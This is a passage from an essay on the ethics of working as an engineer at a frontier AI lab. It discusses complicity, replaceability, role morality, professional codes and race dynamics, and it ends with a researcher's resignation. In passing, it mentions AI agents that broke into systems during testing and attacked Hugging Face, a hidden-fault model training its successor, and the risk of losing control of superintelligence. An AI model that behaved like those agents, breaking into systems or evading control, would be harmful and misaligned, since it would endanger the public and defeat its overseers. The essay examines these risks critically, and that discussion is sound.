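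The engineer in the table would probably fail this test. Even without counting the displaced candidate, the benefits are about 1.8 times the added harm (5 units against 2.8). And if the lab is reckless, the people it endangers have not agreed to the risk. These thresholds are guesses, as the article more or less admits, and they assume that the worker knows the size of the harms and benefits. Still, a consequentialist who takes this advice will refuse many jobs that the formula alone would allow.

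### One in ten billion

Parfit considers it a mistake to ignore tiny chances when the stakes are very high or when people take the chance many times. His point applies to an engineer who thinks that one person's effect on a global catastrophe is too small to count. Suppose each component of a nuclear reactor has a one-in-a-million chance each day of failing in a way that causes a catastrophe. If designers ignored chances that small, and many reactors each had many such components, a catastrophe would follow fairly soon.

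The same goes for a frontier lab. Suppose an engineer's work adds a one-in-ten-billion chance of a catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion people alive. The expected number of deaths is 8 billion ÷ 10 billion, or 0.8, which by this measure is almost as bad as causing one certain death. If the engineer is as replaceable as the one in the basic calculation, who added 2.8 of the 10 units, the expected number falls to about 0.22, which is still serious for a year's work on training efficiency.

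The same calculation applies to benefits. A safety researcher who lowers the chance of the same catastrophe by one in ten billion saves 0.8 lives in expectation. A training engineer could also claim that a more capable model has some tiny chance of helping doctors cure a disease that would otherwise kill millions.

Nobody can measure a one-in-ten-billion change in risk, and often nobody can tell whether the risk has gone up or down. It may be easier to estimate the effect of a larger group first. If a thousand engineers together raise the risk by one in ten million, each raises it by one in ten billion on average. But the average may mislead about any particular engineer, and people can still disagree about whether the group is raising the risk at all. The arithmetic shows only that a small effect is no excuse, and an engineer still needs an independent reason to believe that the effect is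 harmful.

### When there are more contributors than the harm needs

A harm is overdetermined if enough people contribute to it that it would still have happened without any one of them. This differs from replaceability, where the other people are not yet contributing but would take over if someone left. Overdetermined harms are awkward for consequentialists, because if no one person makes a difference, it may seem that nobody has done anything wrong.

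Glover (2003), in *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, the Polish translation of the 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, argues that many of these harms are not really overdetermined. He imagines a hundred armed bandits who each steal one villager's lunch. The next week they have qualms about doing it again, but they realize that every plate holds a hundred beans and that nobody would notice the loss of one. So each bandit takes a single bean from every plate, and they leave believing they have done no harm, although the villagers are just as hungry as the week before.

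Glover concludes that when harm is a matter of degree, a contribution too small to notice counts as a fraction of the harm rather than zero. Each bandit is therefore responsible for a hundred hundredths of a lunch, or one whole lunch. Engineers who each make a model slightly better at writing fraudulent emails would be in the same position if fraud increases steadily as the model improves.

Glover treats sharp thresholds, such as those in elections, differently. A candidate who wins by one vote wins as completely as one who wins by a thousand, so an extra vote for a certain winner has no direct effect on the result. Similarly, if a model is already far more capable than an attacker needs, making it slightly more capable may not help that attack.

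Kagan (2011) describes harms that occur if enough people act in a certain way, although no single person's act seems to make a difference. Consequentialists often reply that some of these acts must cross a threshold and trigger a change. In most cases people don't know where the threshold is. Suppose that a lab starts another risky training run whenever its engineers have saved a thousand hours of computing time. An engineer who saves one hour will probably make no difference, but has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of triggering a whole run. The expected effect is the same as if each hour saved caused a thousandth of a run.

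Nefsky replied that Kagan's argument does not work for every case. There may be no exact point at which one more imperceptible change makes someone's pain worse, and so no chance of reaching it. Even where a threshold exists, people may have good reason to think that the total is nowhere near it. Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, summarises her own proposal that an act can help to bring about an outcome without making a difference to whether it happens. A contribution is superfluous if the outcome is already assured, but while the outcome could still fail because too few people contribute, each contribution makes progress towards it. On this view, an engineer who joins a dangerous project while it is short of staff helps it succeed, even if it would have succeeded without them.

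This fits how most people think about joint efforts, but a consequentialist may find it hard to accept. In *What Is the Point of Helping?*, James Fanciullo doubts that helping gives people the reason to act that Nefsky needs. If the result will be the same either way, it isn't obvious why a consequentialist should care whether an act helped. On Nefsky's account, the engineer may have to answer for taking part, which is closer to Kutz's view.

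Parfit tried to solve the problem within consequentialism, but later changed his mind. In his 1984 example, two men shoot him at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither man makes him worse off, given what the other does. Parfit held that each still acts wrongly because together they harm him. He limited the group to the smallest number of people who, if they had all acted differently, would have spared the victim, so that it would not include everyone on Earth.

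By 1988 Parfit thought that consequentialists never need to appeal to what people do together. He went back to the two gunmen and asked what each had reason to believe. If neither knew about the other, each expected to kill a man who would otherwise have lived, so each acted wrongly in the sense that matters for blame. If they had agreed that both would shoot, each acted wrongly by agreeing, because that made the other more likely to fire. The hard case is when each is certain, without any agreement, that the other will shoot.

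Suppose teams at three labs are about to publish the same method for breaking into hospital computers, and any one publication would give criminals all they need to attack. On Parfit's later view, if there is the slightest chance that the other two teams will hold back, each team should hold back, since doing so can't make things worse and may prevent the attacks. If holding back has drawbacks, each team must weigh them against the chance of preventing the attacks. If a team knows the others will publish, its publication does the hospitals no further harm. Parfit would then look at the team's motives, which may still deserve blame. Real teams are rarely certain what their rivals will do, but many people will think this view is too lenient on a team that is.

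### George and the weapons laboratory

The best-known objection to judging jobs this way comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. *Bernard Williams and Moral Dilemmas* reprints his story about George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. George's health is poor, and his wife's job is straining the family, which has small children. An older chemist offers to get him a post at a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone who will pursue the research with much greater zeal.

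If George would reluctantly do 4 units of harm in the job, and his rival would otherwise certainly get it and do 12, George adds 4 − 12 = −8 units of harm by taking it. By this formula, he should clearly take the job, and his family's need for money is a further reason.

Williams thinks that George has a strong reason to refuse, and he makes two objections to consequentialism. The first, as Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021) explains, is that it makes people responsible for what others do, so George has to answer for the rival's research as if it were his own. The second is about integrity, by which Williams means acting from one's deepest commitments. George's opposition to these weapons is part of who he is, but a consequentialist expects him to set it aside as soon as someone else's enthusiasm for the work means that refusing would have worse consequences.

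Some consequentialists reply that the calculation is incomplete. Glover discusses a scientist with a similar offer and finds several reasons to refuse it. The scientist could look for more useful research, whereas the other applicants may not care whether their work is useful. Refusing on principle may slightly improve the moral climate among scientists, and it is hard to campaign against such work while doing it. A scientist who takes the job and works as slowly as possible without getting fired has to deceive people every day, and the habit may spread to the rest of their life. Constant self-disgust can also erode the self-respect people need to behave well.

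These are good reasons for most scientists, but Glover admits that they won't always be enough. His exception is a scientist quite like George, with little influence, a large family to support and hardly any chance of other work.

At that point a strict consequentialist must say that George should accept. Glover is willing to accept conclusions like this. He suspects that people who refuse in order to keep their hands clean care too much about their own virtue, and he retells a story from *The Brothers Karamazov* in which an angel is pulling a wicked woman out of a lake of fire by an onion, the only thing she ever gave away. When other sinners catch hold of it, she kicks them off, shouting that the onion is hers, and it breaks. Glover can still admire George for refusing. He thinks people confuse admiring someone's character with agreeing that they made the right choice.

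MacAskill grants for the sake of argument that Williams is right about George, but argues that the case has little bearing on most careers. Most graduates, he says, have no deep commitment against the jobs they consider, and others have misunderstood their own commitment. Someone who opposes oil companies because she cares about the climate, for example, may serve that cause better by working for one and giving her salary away. MacAskill's example of integrity is Friedrich Engels, who worked at a capitalist firm, in a job he hated, to support Marx's research.

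The comparison with Engels works for an engineer who has no objection to frontier development as such, but less well for one who thinks training these models is reckless and would be hired to train them. Engels was a communist working in a business that would have run in much the same way without him, and his job was not to work against communism. George is also a poor model for the training engineer in one respect. His taking the job reduces the harm because he will be bad at it, and a lab would notice if an engineer hired to speed up its training runs failed to do so.

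### What if everyone reasoned this way?

If ten engineers are qualified for a post on a reckless project, each can say that one of the other nine will take it. Each may be right, but only because others are willing to take it. If all ten refused, p in the formula would be zero, and any one of them who then took the post would add the full 10 units of harm.

Rule consequentialists judge an act by whether it follows the rules that would have the best results if people generally accepted them, rather than by the act's own results. If engineers generally refused reckless work, the project would have no staff, while a rule of accepting whenever someone else would accept keeps it going indefinitely. So a rule consequentialist can hold that the engineer should refuse even when a replacement is certain.

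Glover doubts that asking "what if everyone did that?" helps. He cites the philosopher David Lyons, who argued that the answer depends on how fully we describe the act. If the description includes the fact that an equally qualified person would otherwise take the job, people who follow the test will act just as a consequentialist would advise. If it leaves that fact out, the test may be dangerous. For example, a country that disarms because it would be good if all countries did may be destroyed by one that doesn't. Parfit makes a similar point in his 1988 draft. He thinks people who ignore what others will do may sometimes gain by it, but will lose more often.

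A rule consequentialist can answer that people have to learn the rule and apply it to themselves. An exception for jobs that someone else would take is easy to abuse, since almost any applicant can persuade themselves that it applies. The risk of abuse also gives ordinary consequentialists, who think that only results ultimately matter, a reason to follow simple rules in practice, as 80,000 Hours advises.

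If only scrupulous engineers follow the rule, the project will still hire people who worry less. Some rule consequentialists therefore add a rule to prevent disasters, even if that means breaking another rule. George could probably appeal to this rule only if his rival's zeal was likely to kill a great many people. At a frontier lab, though, people on nearly every side of the argument say they are trying to prevent a disaster, so the rule would excuse almost anyone unless it also required good evidence that taking the job will help.

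## What the engineer's professional role permits and demands

Kutz judges the training engineer by what the engineer takes part in, and a consequentialist judges by results. Neither gives much weight to the engineer's professional role. Yet most people accept that a job can make a moral difference. A surgeon may cut people open, and a defence lawyer may try to get a guilty client acquitted. Luban and Wendel (2017), in *Philosophical Legal Ethics*, define role morality as the moral obligations and permissions that come with a social role. They quote the historian Thomas Macaulay, who asked why a lawyer in a wig would do for a guinea what he would otherwise think it "wicked and infamous to do for an empire".

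Some engineers argue that their role makes a project's purpose none of their business, while their professional societies argue that the same role gives engineers a greater duty to the public than other people have.

### Leaving the ends to others

On the first view, engineers build things, while managers, customers and legislators decide what to build and for whom. Lawyers have worked out a similar position in detail, which legal ethicists call the "standard conception". It holds that a lawyer should pursue the client's lawful interests zealously, take no side on whether those interests are good, and be exempt from moral criticism for helping. A training engineer who thought this way would make the model as capable as the chips allow and leave the rest to the people in charge.

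There are good reasons for engineers to defer to managers on whether a project should go ahead. Thousands of people work on a frontier model, and if each of them reopened that question with every task, the lab would finish nothing, including its safeguards. An engineer who sees one part of a training run also knows little about the contracts, the test results or rivals' work, and may be a worse judge of the project than a manager.

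The argument from democracy is harder to answer. Luban and Wendel describe a group of writers who defend the lawyer's role by pointing to its place in a society whose members disagree deeply about right and wrong. Such people can live together only if they accept institutions that settle some questions for them. Nobody elected the staff of a frontier lab, and if they blocked every use of AI they disapproved of, they would exercise a great deal of power over everyone else. The Pentagon relied on much the same argument when it asked to use Claude for "all lawful purposes".

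But deferring to legislators about a risk makes sense only if they have made a decision about it, whether by passing a rule or by deliberately choosing not to. The argument from ignorance can also work against the engineer. Dent (2018) points out in *Ethical Considerations for AI Researchers* that the government agencies and others who deploy AI generally can't assess the models and assumptions in it, so the duty to inform them falls on its makers. He cites two researchers who sent 42 records requests about governments' predictive software to authorities in 23 American states. Only one authority could provide information about the algorithms and how they were developed. Customers and legislators can hardly choose the ends well if engineers don't tell them what the system does.

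### The executioner of Paris

In *Ethics for Adversaries*, Applbaum (2000) tests professional excuses on the extreme case of Charles-Henri Sanson, whom Louis XVI appointed executioner of Paris. Sanson served the monarchy for decades, and after the Revolution he executed the king and then members of each faction that lost power.

In an earlier article, *Professional Detachment* (1995), Applbaum has Sanson defend himself against the writer Louis-Sébastien Mercier. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 26 Applbaum, “Professional Detachment”* summarises the exchange. Sanson argues that the courts decide who dies and the executioner carries out their decision. If he acted on his own opinion of each sentence, he would replace the rule of law with arbitrariness. Mercier replies that the law may require executions, but it doesn't require anyone to become an executioner. Sanson answers that people who approve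 of the death penalty cannot consistently condemn the man who carries it out in their name. Mercier complains that Sanson kills for any boss. Sanson says that he serves public order, since mobs would do the killing without him, and that he would resign if the state became so unstable that his obedience could no longer preserve order.

Mercier asks only that Sanson refuse some of the executions. Sanson thinks this would make things worse, because he would be personally condemning the people he still agreed to kill, which would make him an assassin. So he believes he must judge the role as a whole and then do everything it requires, even if that means executing an innocent person condemned by a properly authorised court.

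A training engineer can use only part of this defence. Sanson relied on a court that was supposed to hear the evidence before he acted, but a lab's own managers usually decide whether to start a training run, and they stand to profit if it goes ahead. Selective refusal also does less damage to engineering than to Sanson's trade. An engineer who declines to work on a targeting system may seem to endorse whatever work they still accept, but endorsing a translation tool is not disgraceful. Sanson at least said when he would resign, and an engineer who relies on the role should be able to do the same.

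Applbaum distinguishes Sanson from Adolf Eichmann, the Nazi official who hid behind bureaucratic language. Sanson could not disguise from himself what he was doing, and he was so notorious that people demanded explanations. The training engineer is worse placed in both respects, because the figures on the screen measure speed and cost, and strangers rarely ask what they are for.

Applbaum concludes that institutions ordinarily cannot "mint moral permissions" to do what would otherwise be wrong. Luban (2008), in *The Inevitability of Conscience*, borrows one of his examples. A home run through a neighbour's window counts under the rules of baseball, which don't cover broken windows, but the batter still has to pay for the glass. Applbaum then imagines "acidball", which is baseball with an extra rule that dissolves the players' ordinary liabilities. Players could not avoid paying for the window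 by announcing that the game was acidball. Similarly, a lab's rule that only its release team decides about releases settles who decides within the lab, but it cannot cancel what an engineer owes to people outside.

### Tracing the excuse back to the institution

The legal philosopher David Luban accepts that a role can sometimes justify an act that would otherwise be wrong. To justify the act, the person must show that the institution is morally good, that its structure requires the role, that the role requires a certain obligation, and that the obligation requires the act (Luban 1988, quoted in Wasserman 1990, *Should a Good Lawyer Do the Right Thing?*). Luban then weighs this justification against the ordinary moral reasons for refusing.

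In his main example, a logistics officer for a famine charity needs trucks from a local boss. She overhears the boss order a murder for that night, and he tells her that she won't get the trucks if the victim escapes. She can argue that her silence will get her the trucks, that the trucks will carry the food, and that the food will save many innocent lives. The same argument would fail for an anthropologist who needed the boss's help with her research, because what she might learn is not worth a life.

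Suppose a manager at a frontier lab tells the training engineer to start a large run on Friday, although the team that monitors the model needs another week to get ready.

1. **The institution.** The engineer has to show that the lab does enough good. Medical research and useful tools count, and so does making the whole field safer, if the lab really does that. Profit alone would support even less than the anthropologists' research. If frontier development is itself reckless, the excuse fails at this step.
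2. **The role.** The lab can't build stronger models without people who make training efficient. This helps the engineer if the good depends on stronger models, but not if it lies in making existing models safer or getting them into hospitals.
3. **The obligation.** Engineers have to work competently and stick to a plan, or no run would ever finish. It is harder to show that the lab's good depends on meeting every deadline, especially one that exists only to beat a rival's release date.
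4. **The act.** A duty to meet every deadline would require starting on Friday. A duty to work competently would not, and might well require waiting for the monitors.

The excuse therefore fails for the Friday start, even if the lab is a good institution. It might work for a routine task, such as fixing a bug that wastes computing time. Wasserman notes that such a justification is only as strong as its weakest link, so an institution that is merely no worse than the alternatives cannot excuse much. Luban gives the broadest excuse to criminal defence lawyers because they protect a weak person from a powerful state. A frontier lab, by contrast, is usually much more powerful than the people its models might harm.

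Wasserman thinks even this is too generous. He discusses two lawyers whose client, accused of one murder, told them about two other teenage victims. They kept the secret while the families still hoped their children were alive. If lawyers routinely revealed such things, clients would stop trusting them, but one discreet tip to the police would hardly have harmed the practice of criminal defence. So the value of the practice does not show that their silence was necessary.

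The same objection applies to the engineer, since the lab could go on doing good if one person refused to start one run. It is especially awkward for an engineer who also argues that they are replaceable. If someone else would start the run anyway, refusing would prevent neither the harm nor the good the lab does, so the engineer's role would give them no reason to start it.

### What the codes require

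Engineering societies hold people more answerable because of their professional role. The American National Society of Professional Engineers requires its members to put the safety, health and welfare of the public first. The Association for Computing Machinery, an international society of computing professionals, similarly calls the public good "the paramount consideration" in its current code (ACM, 2018).

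The code gives engineers little excuse for only following instructions. It says that people can cause harm by carrying out "assigned duties", and that those responsible must then undo or reduce the harm as far as they can. Professionals should treat their own ethical judgement as the "final guide" in deciding whether to take on an assignment.

Computing professionals must also report any sign of a risk of harm. If their leaders do nothing, they may need to "blow the whistle", though they should check the facts first, because misguided reports can do harm too. They may break confidentiality to reveal violations of the law or of the code, but only to the appropriate authorities. Whether whistleblower law would protect them is a separate question. By this standard, the OpenAI team that saw agents using the message board in late May needed to make sure that someone with the power to stop the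 tests understood what was happening.

In its code of ethics, the ACM asks for "extraordinary care" with machine learning. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its makers must reassess them frequently as people use it, or not deploy it. Taken strictly, this rule covers every frontier model. But the break-ins of 2026 happened during testing, so an engineer who considered risk only at deployment would have been too late. The ACM also warns that it may be best not to build a system whose misuse is predictable. Since labs expect some misuse of every model, the engineer still has to judge how much expected misuse is enough reason not to build one.

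### Robert Lund's two hats

In *Thinking Like an Engineer* (1991), the philosopher Michael Davis uses the *Challenger* disaster to explain why a professional should follow such a code even under pressure. On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised against launching *Challenger* the next morning. They feared that cold weather would stop the boosters' rubber seals from working. Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, at first backed them. NASA objected, and Lund's boss, Jerald Mason, told him to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his mind. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

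Davis thinks Lund could have defended the decision as a manager. The evidence about the seals was incomplete, and managers are used to weighing a risk against a customer's wishes. But Lund held his post because the company needed an engineer's judgement, and engineers had agreed to put safety first.

Davis treats a code of ethics as an agreement among the members of a profession. An engineer who objects alone may lose the job to someone more willing. George faces the same problem in Bernard Williams's example, since the job he refuses would go to a keener chemist. If engineers can rely on one another to object, an employer gains little by replacing one of them. Every engineer benefits from this protection, so it would be unfair to rely on the others and then give in to one's own employer. This gives the training engineer a reply to the argument from replaceability, but only if the other candidates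 for the job accept the same code.

### Is AI engineering a profession?

Professional codes probably do little to constrain AI engineers. AI engineers need no licence, and no disciplinary body can stop them from practising. ACM can discipline only its own members, and its heaviest penalty is expulsion, which would not prevent an engineer from keeping the same job. Don Gotterbarn, who led the revision of ACM's code, told Xconomy, in *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (2018), that the association had disciplined or expelled some members under the previous version but that "it didn't happen a lot". He said the association now preferred to talk to people about what they had done. A 2018 experiment by McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill found that asking software developers to consider the code made no difference to their ethical decisions.

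Davis would not regard AI engineers' lack of a licence as decisive, since he counts the many unlicensed engineers in American industry as professionals. He defines a profession as people in the same occupation who organise themselves to earn a living by openly serving a moral ideal, and who hold themselves to more than the law and the market require. AI engineers could form such a profession without waiting for a government to license them.

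The lack of an agreed safety standard is a bigger obstacle. A structural engineer who objects to a bridge can point to a load limit that other engineers recognise, but an engineer training a model has no accepted limit for the risk of losing control of it. For systems that become part of society's infrastructure, ACM makes it a duty to develop standards of care if none exist. The London-based Institution of Civil Engineers overhauled its code in April, partly because of the challenges AI poses for its members (ICE, 2026).

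Without agreed standards, the role also gives the engineer less of an excuse. Sanson appealed to high ethical and technical standards that other executioners could judge him by, and an AI engineer can't yet make that appeal. People also have a duty not to endanger others whether or not they belong to a profession.

### Many hands

A large organisation can do serious harm even though nobody in it seems to be responsible. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands", and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum later applied it to computing. Blame normally requires both knowledge and control, and a large organisation can divide both among so many people that no one has enough of either.

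Before both the OpenAI break-in and the Minab strike, somebody noticed a warning sign, but its significance never reached the people who could have acted on it. People in a chain like this can often truthfully say that they didn't know the whole story. That may excuse them for the outcome, but not for failing to ask an obvious question or pass on a warning. The people who designed the chain may also be at fault if warnings predictably got lost in it.

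A duty to report risks suits large organisations well because an engineer can fulfil it without knowing everything or having the power to stop the project. It works less well if nobody will listen. *Excuses, excuses* uses Thompson's and Nissenbaum's work to examine earlier studies of AI developers. It concludes that developers consider themselves responsible for more than their role, but that they lack a strong community to scrutinise their choices and their workplaces often make it hard to act on their values.

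### What developers say about their own power

Tricia Griffin, who interviewed more than 40 AI developers for her doctorate, thinks legal responsibility should rest with companies or their chief executives. But in *AI's moral architects*, from Maastricht University, she argues that developers are moral agents and should account for their choices.

Between February and October 2022, Griffin interviewed 40 developers from various industries and parts of the world. She found 30 through LinkedIn or email and the other ten through referrals. She promised them anonymity and asked them not to discuss particular employers or projects. Among other things, she asked whether they could pause a project, or withdraw part of a working system, to investigate a possible harm, and whether developers in their position ought to have that power.

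| | Have the power | Ought to have it |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 17 | 16 |
| Only to raise it with others | 13 | 18 |
| No | 7 | 1 |
| Not asked | 3 | 5 |

Three said they would step in to prevent harm even without permission, and seven knew of developers who had stopped a project for ethical reasons. Many thought a senior developer should be able to act directly, while a junior one should only raise the alarm.

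The developers also made ethical decisions that looked like technical ones. One described balancing safety against fairness and deciding how much of each to accept. Another said that no government would openly tell developers to favour one group at another's expense, so developers ended up making such choices themselves. If these accounts are typical, engineers cannot leave the choice of goals entirely to managers and legislators, because engineers settle some of those goals in the course of their work.

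Even so, 17 of the 40 called their occupation neither ethical nor unethical, and several described the technology as just a tool. When Griffin asked what the occupation was for, the most common answer was that it depended on the industry. Developers would pursue health in a hospital, justice in a law firm, and perhaps only accuracy at a weapons maker. Griffin and two colleagues call such people "ethical chameleons". Sanson worked for every regime, but he claimed to serve the same purpose under all of them.

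The sample is small and consists of people willing to talk about ethics, who may be more conscientious than most. Griffin could not check whether employers would have let the 17 stop a project. The interviews ended just before ChatGPT came out and did not focus on frontier labs, where stopping a large training run can cost far more than withdrawing part of a hospital's scheduling software.

### Vardi's change of mind

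Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University and former editor-in-chief of ACM's magazine, once defended something close to the view that legislators should decide which ends are acceptable. In *Are We Having An Ethical Crisis in Computing?* (2019), he argued that the problem with surveillance capitalism, the business of profiting from people's personal data, was that it was legal, not that it was unethical. He thought it unreasonable to expect companies to give up profitable business that the law allowed.

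At the end of 2024 he took part of this back. In *I Was Wrong about the Ethics Crisis*, Vardi still wants better laws, but he also asks whether it is ethical to work for the big technology companies, and answers "It depends." He assumes that most readers would think it wrong to work for a tobacco company, then asks about the staff of Uber under its former chief executive Travis Kalanick. Many of them, he writes, stayed even though they knew the company was skirting regulations and dismissing safety problems. He suspects that high salaries discourage people from asking such questions. But he offers no test for which companies are acceptable, so a training engineer who agrees with him still has to find one.

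One commenter on theodp's post *Is It Ethical To Work For Big Tech?*, on the technology forum Slashdot, had written software for a once-popular Wi-Fi chip. The commenter wrote that people had used it to kill and to save lives, but that nearly all its users just read email or watched cat videos, and that any technology can be abused. Another commenter asked whether that defence would work for a programmer who handed code directly to a person they knew meant harm. The Wi-Fi programmer is in much the same position as the chip designer, while the second commenter's question could fairly be put to a defence engineer whose customer is fighting an unjust war.

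Another commenter argued that people who have to pay for food and housing can't afford to choose an ethical employer. That is true of many data labellers but, as someone pointed out in reply, developers at the big companies earn far more than average and could work elsewhere.

Another suggestion was that technology workers should form unions, because a company can ignore a few objectors but not a strike. An opponent feared that a union would shut out anyone who refused unethical work. That could happen if the union cared only about pay, but a union could also give engineers the mutual protection that Davis hoped for from a code. A manager can ask someone else if one engineer refuses to start the run on Friday, but will probably have to wait until the monitors are ready if the whole team refuses.

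## Is frontier development itself wrong, and what must a worker know

People who agree on every principle of complicity can still reach opposite conclusions about the same engineer because they disagree about whether it is wrong for a frontier lab to build ever stronger models. If it isn't wrong, the engineers who train the models need to worry only about particular misuses. If it is reckless, everyone who does capability work contributes to a wrong just by doing their job.

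Taking a risk is reckless only if the risk is unjustified, so the disagreement is partly about how large the risk is and partly about what could justify it.

### The case that it is wrong

A frontier lab may be risking the lives of people who never agreed to it and can't opt out. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped invent the technology, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10 to 20 percent, and that Amodei said in 2025 there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly". Axios asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, though those passengers, unlike the people a lab puts at risk, could get off the plane.

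Imposing even a modest chance of killing everyone would need a far better justification than driving does. Every driver endangers pedestrians without asking them, but the risk is small, the law limits it, and nearly everyone benefits from cars.

The labs also have no reliable way to align AI systems, meaning to get them to do what their developers intend. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote in September that researchers can "nudge" models towards better behaviour but cannot robustly align them. Insofar as there is a plan, Marks added, it is to make models good enough at alignment work that they can align their successors better than people can align today's models. The plan's weakness is that a model with a hidden fault would be relied on to keep such faults out of the next one. Paul Christiano once led alignment research at OpenAI and joined its board in September.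 He expects that if a lab without better alignment methods built superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, people would "permanently lose control of it".

Competition makes it harder to wait for better methods. Nolan (2026) writes in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that OpenAI told reporters it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one on 28 August. That was less than six weeks after the company disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face.

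Even some of the people who run the labs accept part of this case. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that building AI too fast is "reckless". He thinks progress has sped up drastically since about the summer of 2026, mainly because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build the next generation of AI. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could take over computers across the whole internet. He concludes that the labs must slow down. If he is right, the pace since the summer has been too fast, and a lab that kept that pace needs some further excuse.

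### The case that it is permissible

Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, delay would also lead to deaths. Many of the people at risk also stand to benefit, which makes the risk easier to justify than one that enriches only the people who impose it. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts AI's great potential more than he argues for it. The promise of cures is also a weak argument against slowing down, since a slower lab would still deliver them, only later.

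Others think the danger is much smaller. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, though he takes seriously the chance of AI-caused disasters such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) expects self-improvement to be "lossy", because models are already superhuman at some mathematics and programming but much weaker elsewhere, and people in large organisations still have to decide what to build and who gets the computing power. If he is right, frontier development is dangerous in the way early aviation was, and labs will have time to notice their mistakes.

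A lab at the frontier may also influence rules and norms. Amodei wants a "race to the top", in which a company shows that it can be careful and still make money, so that its rivals have to compete on safety. Anthropic has committed to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, and it wants governments to require the same of other labs. A company with weak models would be less likely to set such an example.

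In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei about the race to the bottom but asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race. He thinks regulation can change what companies find profitable. If so, safer norms don't depend on a well-meaning company getting ahead. A lab can use its influence to weaken rules as well as strengthen them, so a worker who justifies their job by the lab's influence should look at what the lab has lobbied for.

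### The less careful rival

Many people at the labs defend their work by saying that if they stopped, a worse company or country would develop frontier AI first. According to Semafor's summary, Amodei argued in a January 2026 essay that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies, yet carefully enough to avoid catastrophe.

This resembles the argument from replaceability, except that the careful lab usually doesn't replace the careless one. An applicant who takes a job keeps someone else from getting it, but when a careful lab trains a powerful model, the careless lab usually trains one too. So the careful lab must do more than take greater care than its rival. It has to make the rival's system less likely or less dangerous, perhaps by winning stricter laws or by building up a lead that it then uses to work on safety. The rival must also be capable of building its system at about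 the same time without the careful lab's help. A lab may be helping to create its own rival if its successes attract investors and show competitors what works.

Whether a careful lab lowers the risk of catastrophe by joining the race can depend on small differences, as an invented example shows. Suppose that only the first superintelligent system matters. A careless lab working alone would build it with a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, and a careful lab working alone would do so with a 5 percent risk. If the careful lab joins in, it has an even chance of being first, but racing adds two percentage points to the risk at each lab. The overall risk is then the average of 7 and 12 percent, or 9.5 percent, which is slightly lower than if the careful lab had stayed out. If racing adds three points instead, the overall risk is 10.5 percent, and the careful lab has made things worse. A one-point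 change reverses the result, and nobody knows the real figures that precisely.

Every lab can use the argument at the same time, and most can do so truthfully. If five labs differ in how careful they are, four can point to a less careful one, and the fifth probably thinks it can too, so all five keep building. Governments can reason the same way about each other.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by continuing, whatever the others do, yet all would be better off if they all held back. If that is right, the argument gives a lab a reason not to stop alone, but no reason to reject an enforceable agreement under which everyone slows down. A lab that sincerely relies on the argument should therefore want such an agreement and help make it possible by letting outsiders check what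 it is doing.

By this test, the labs' position is better in 2026 than it was, since Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, both now say they favour some form of pacing. But the appeal to rivals also weakens as more of them say they would slow down too. In the second essay that Mowshowitz reviews, Amodei proposes a legal speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. A lab that supported such a limit in public and then worked to weaken it could no longer fairly blame its rivals.

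The lab's excuse that it is keeping worse rivals from getting ahead doesn't always cover an individual engineer. Under the test Gardner applies to the arms dealer, the engineer must have taken the job for that reason. Some of Anthropic's staff may have done so, but the excuse doesn't cover someone who joined for the salary, even if the company's founders had that motive.

### Coxon leaves, Hubinger and Marks stay

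On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a pretraining researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He said that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the ...", and that many executives and senior researchers sounded calmer in the press than in private.

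The Week's *'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) quotes Coxon on why people at AI companies keep building AI. He thought many people at OpenAI had not fully taken in what was at stake. Those at Anthropic had, he thought, but they believed that nobody else would act responsibly, "so they must do it themselves, despite the risk". Coxon had joined the company because of its reputation for safety, but he came to think that no company could responsibly build AI that outperforms people across a wide range of tasks unless governments intervened or the whole industry slowed down.

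Coxon was hopeful about coordination because the Hugging Face attack had made agreements between American labs more likely. But he thought that preventing a global race might require "costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". In another post, which paddo quotes in *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), he objected to a private company launching the final stage of the race from Slack, its office messaging program. He also urged other researchers to think twice about their work and to consider taking "this moment to call for different conditions", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026).

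The next day he gave an interview, reported in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He had been at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before he would have received any shares, though he still held some in OpenAI. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he was concerned about the future: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut ...".

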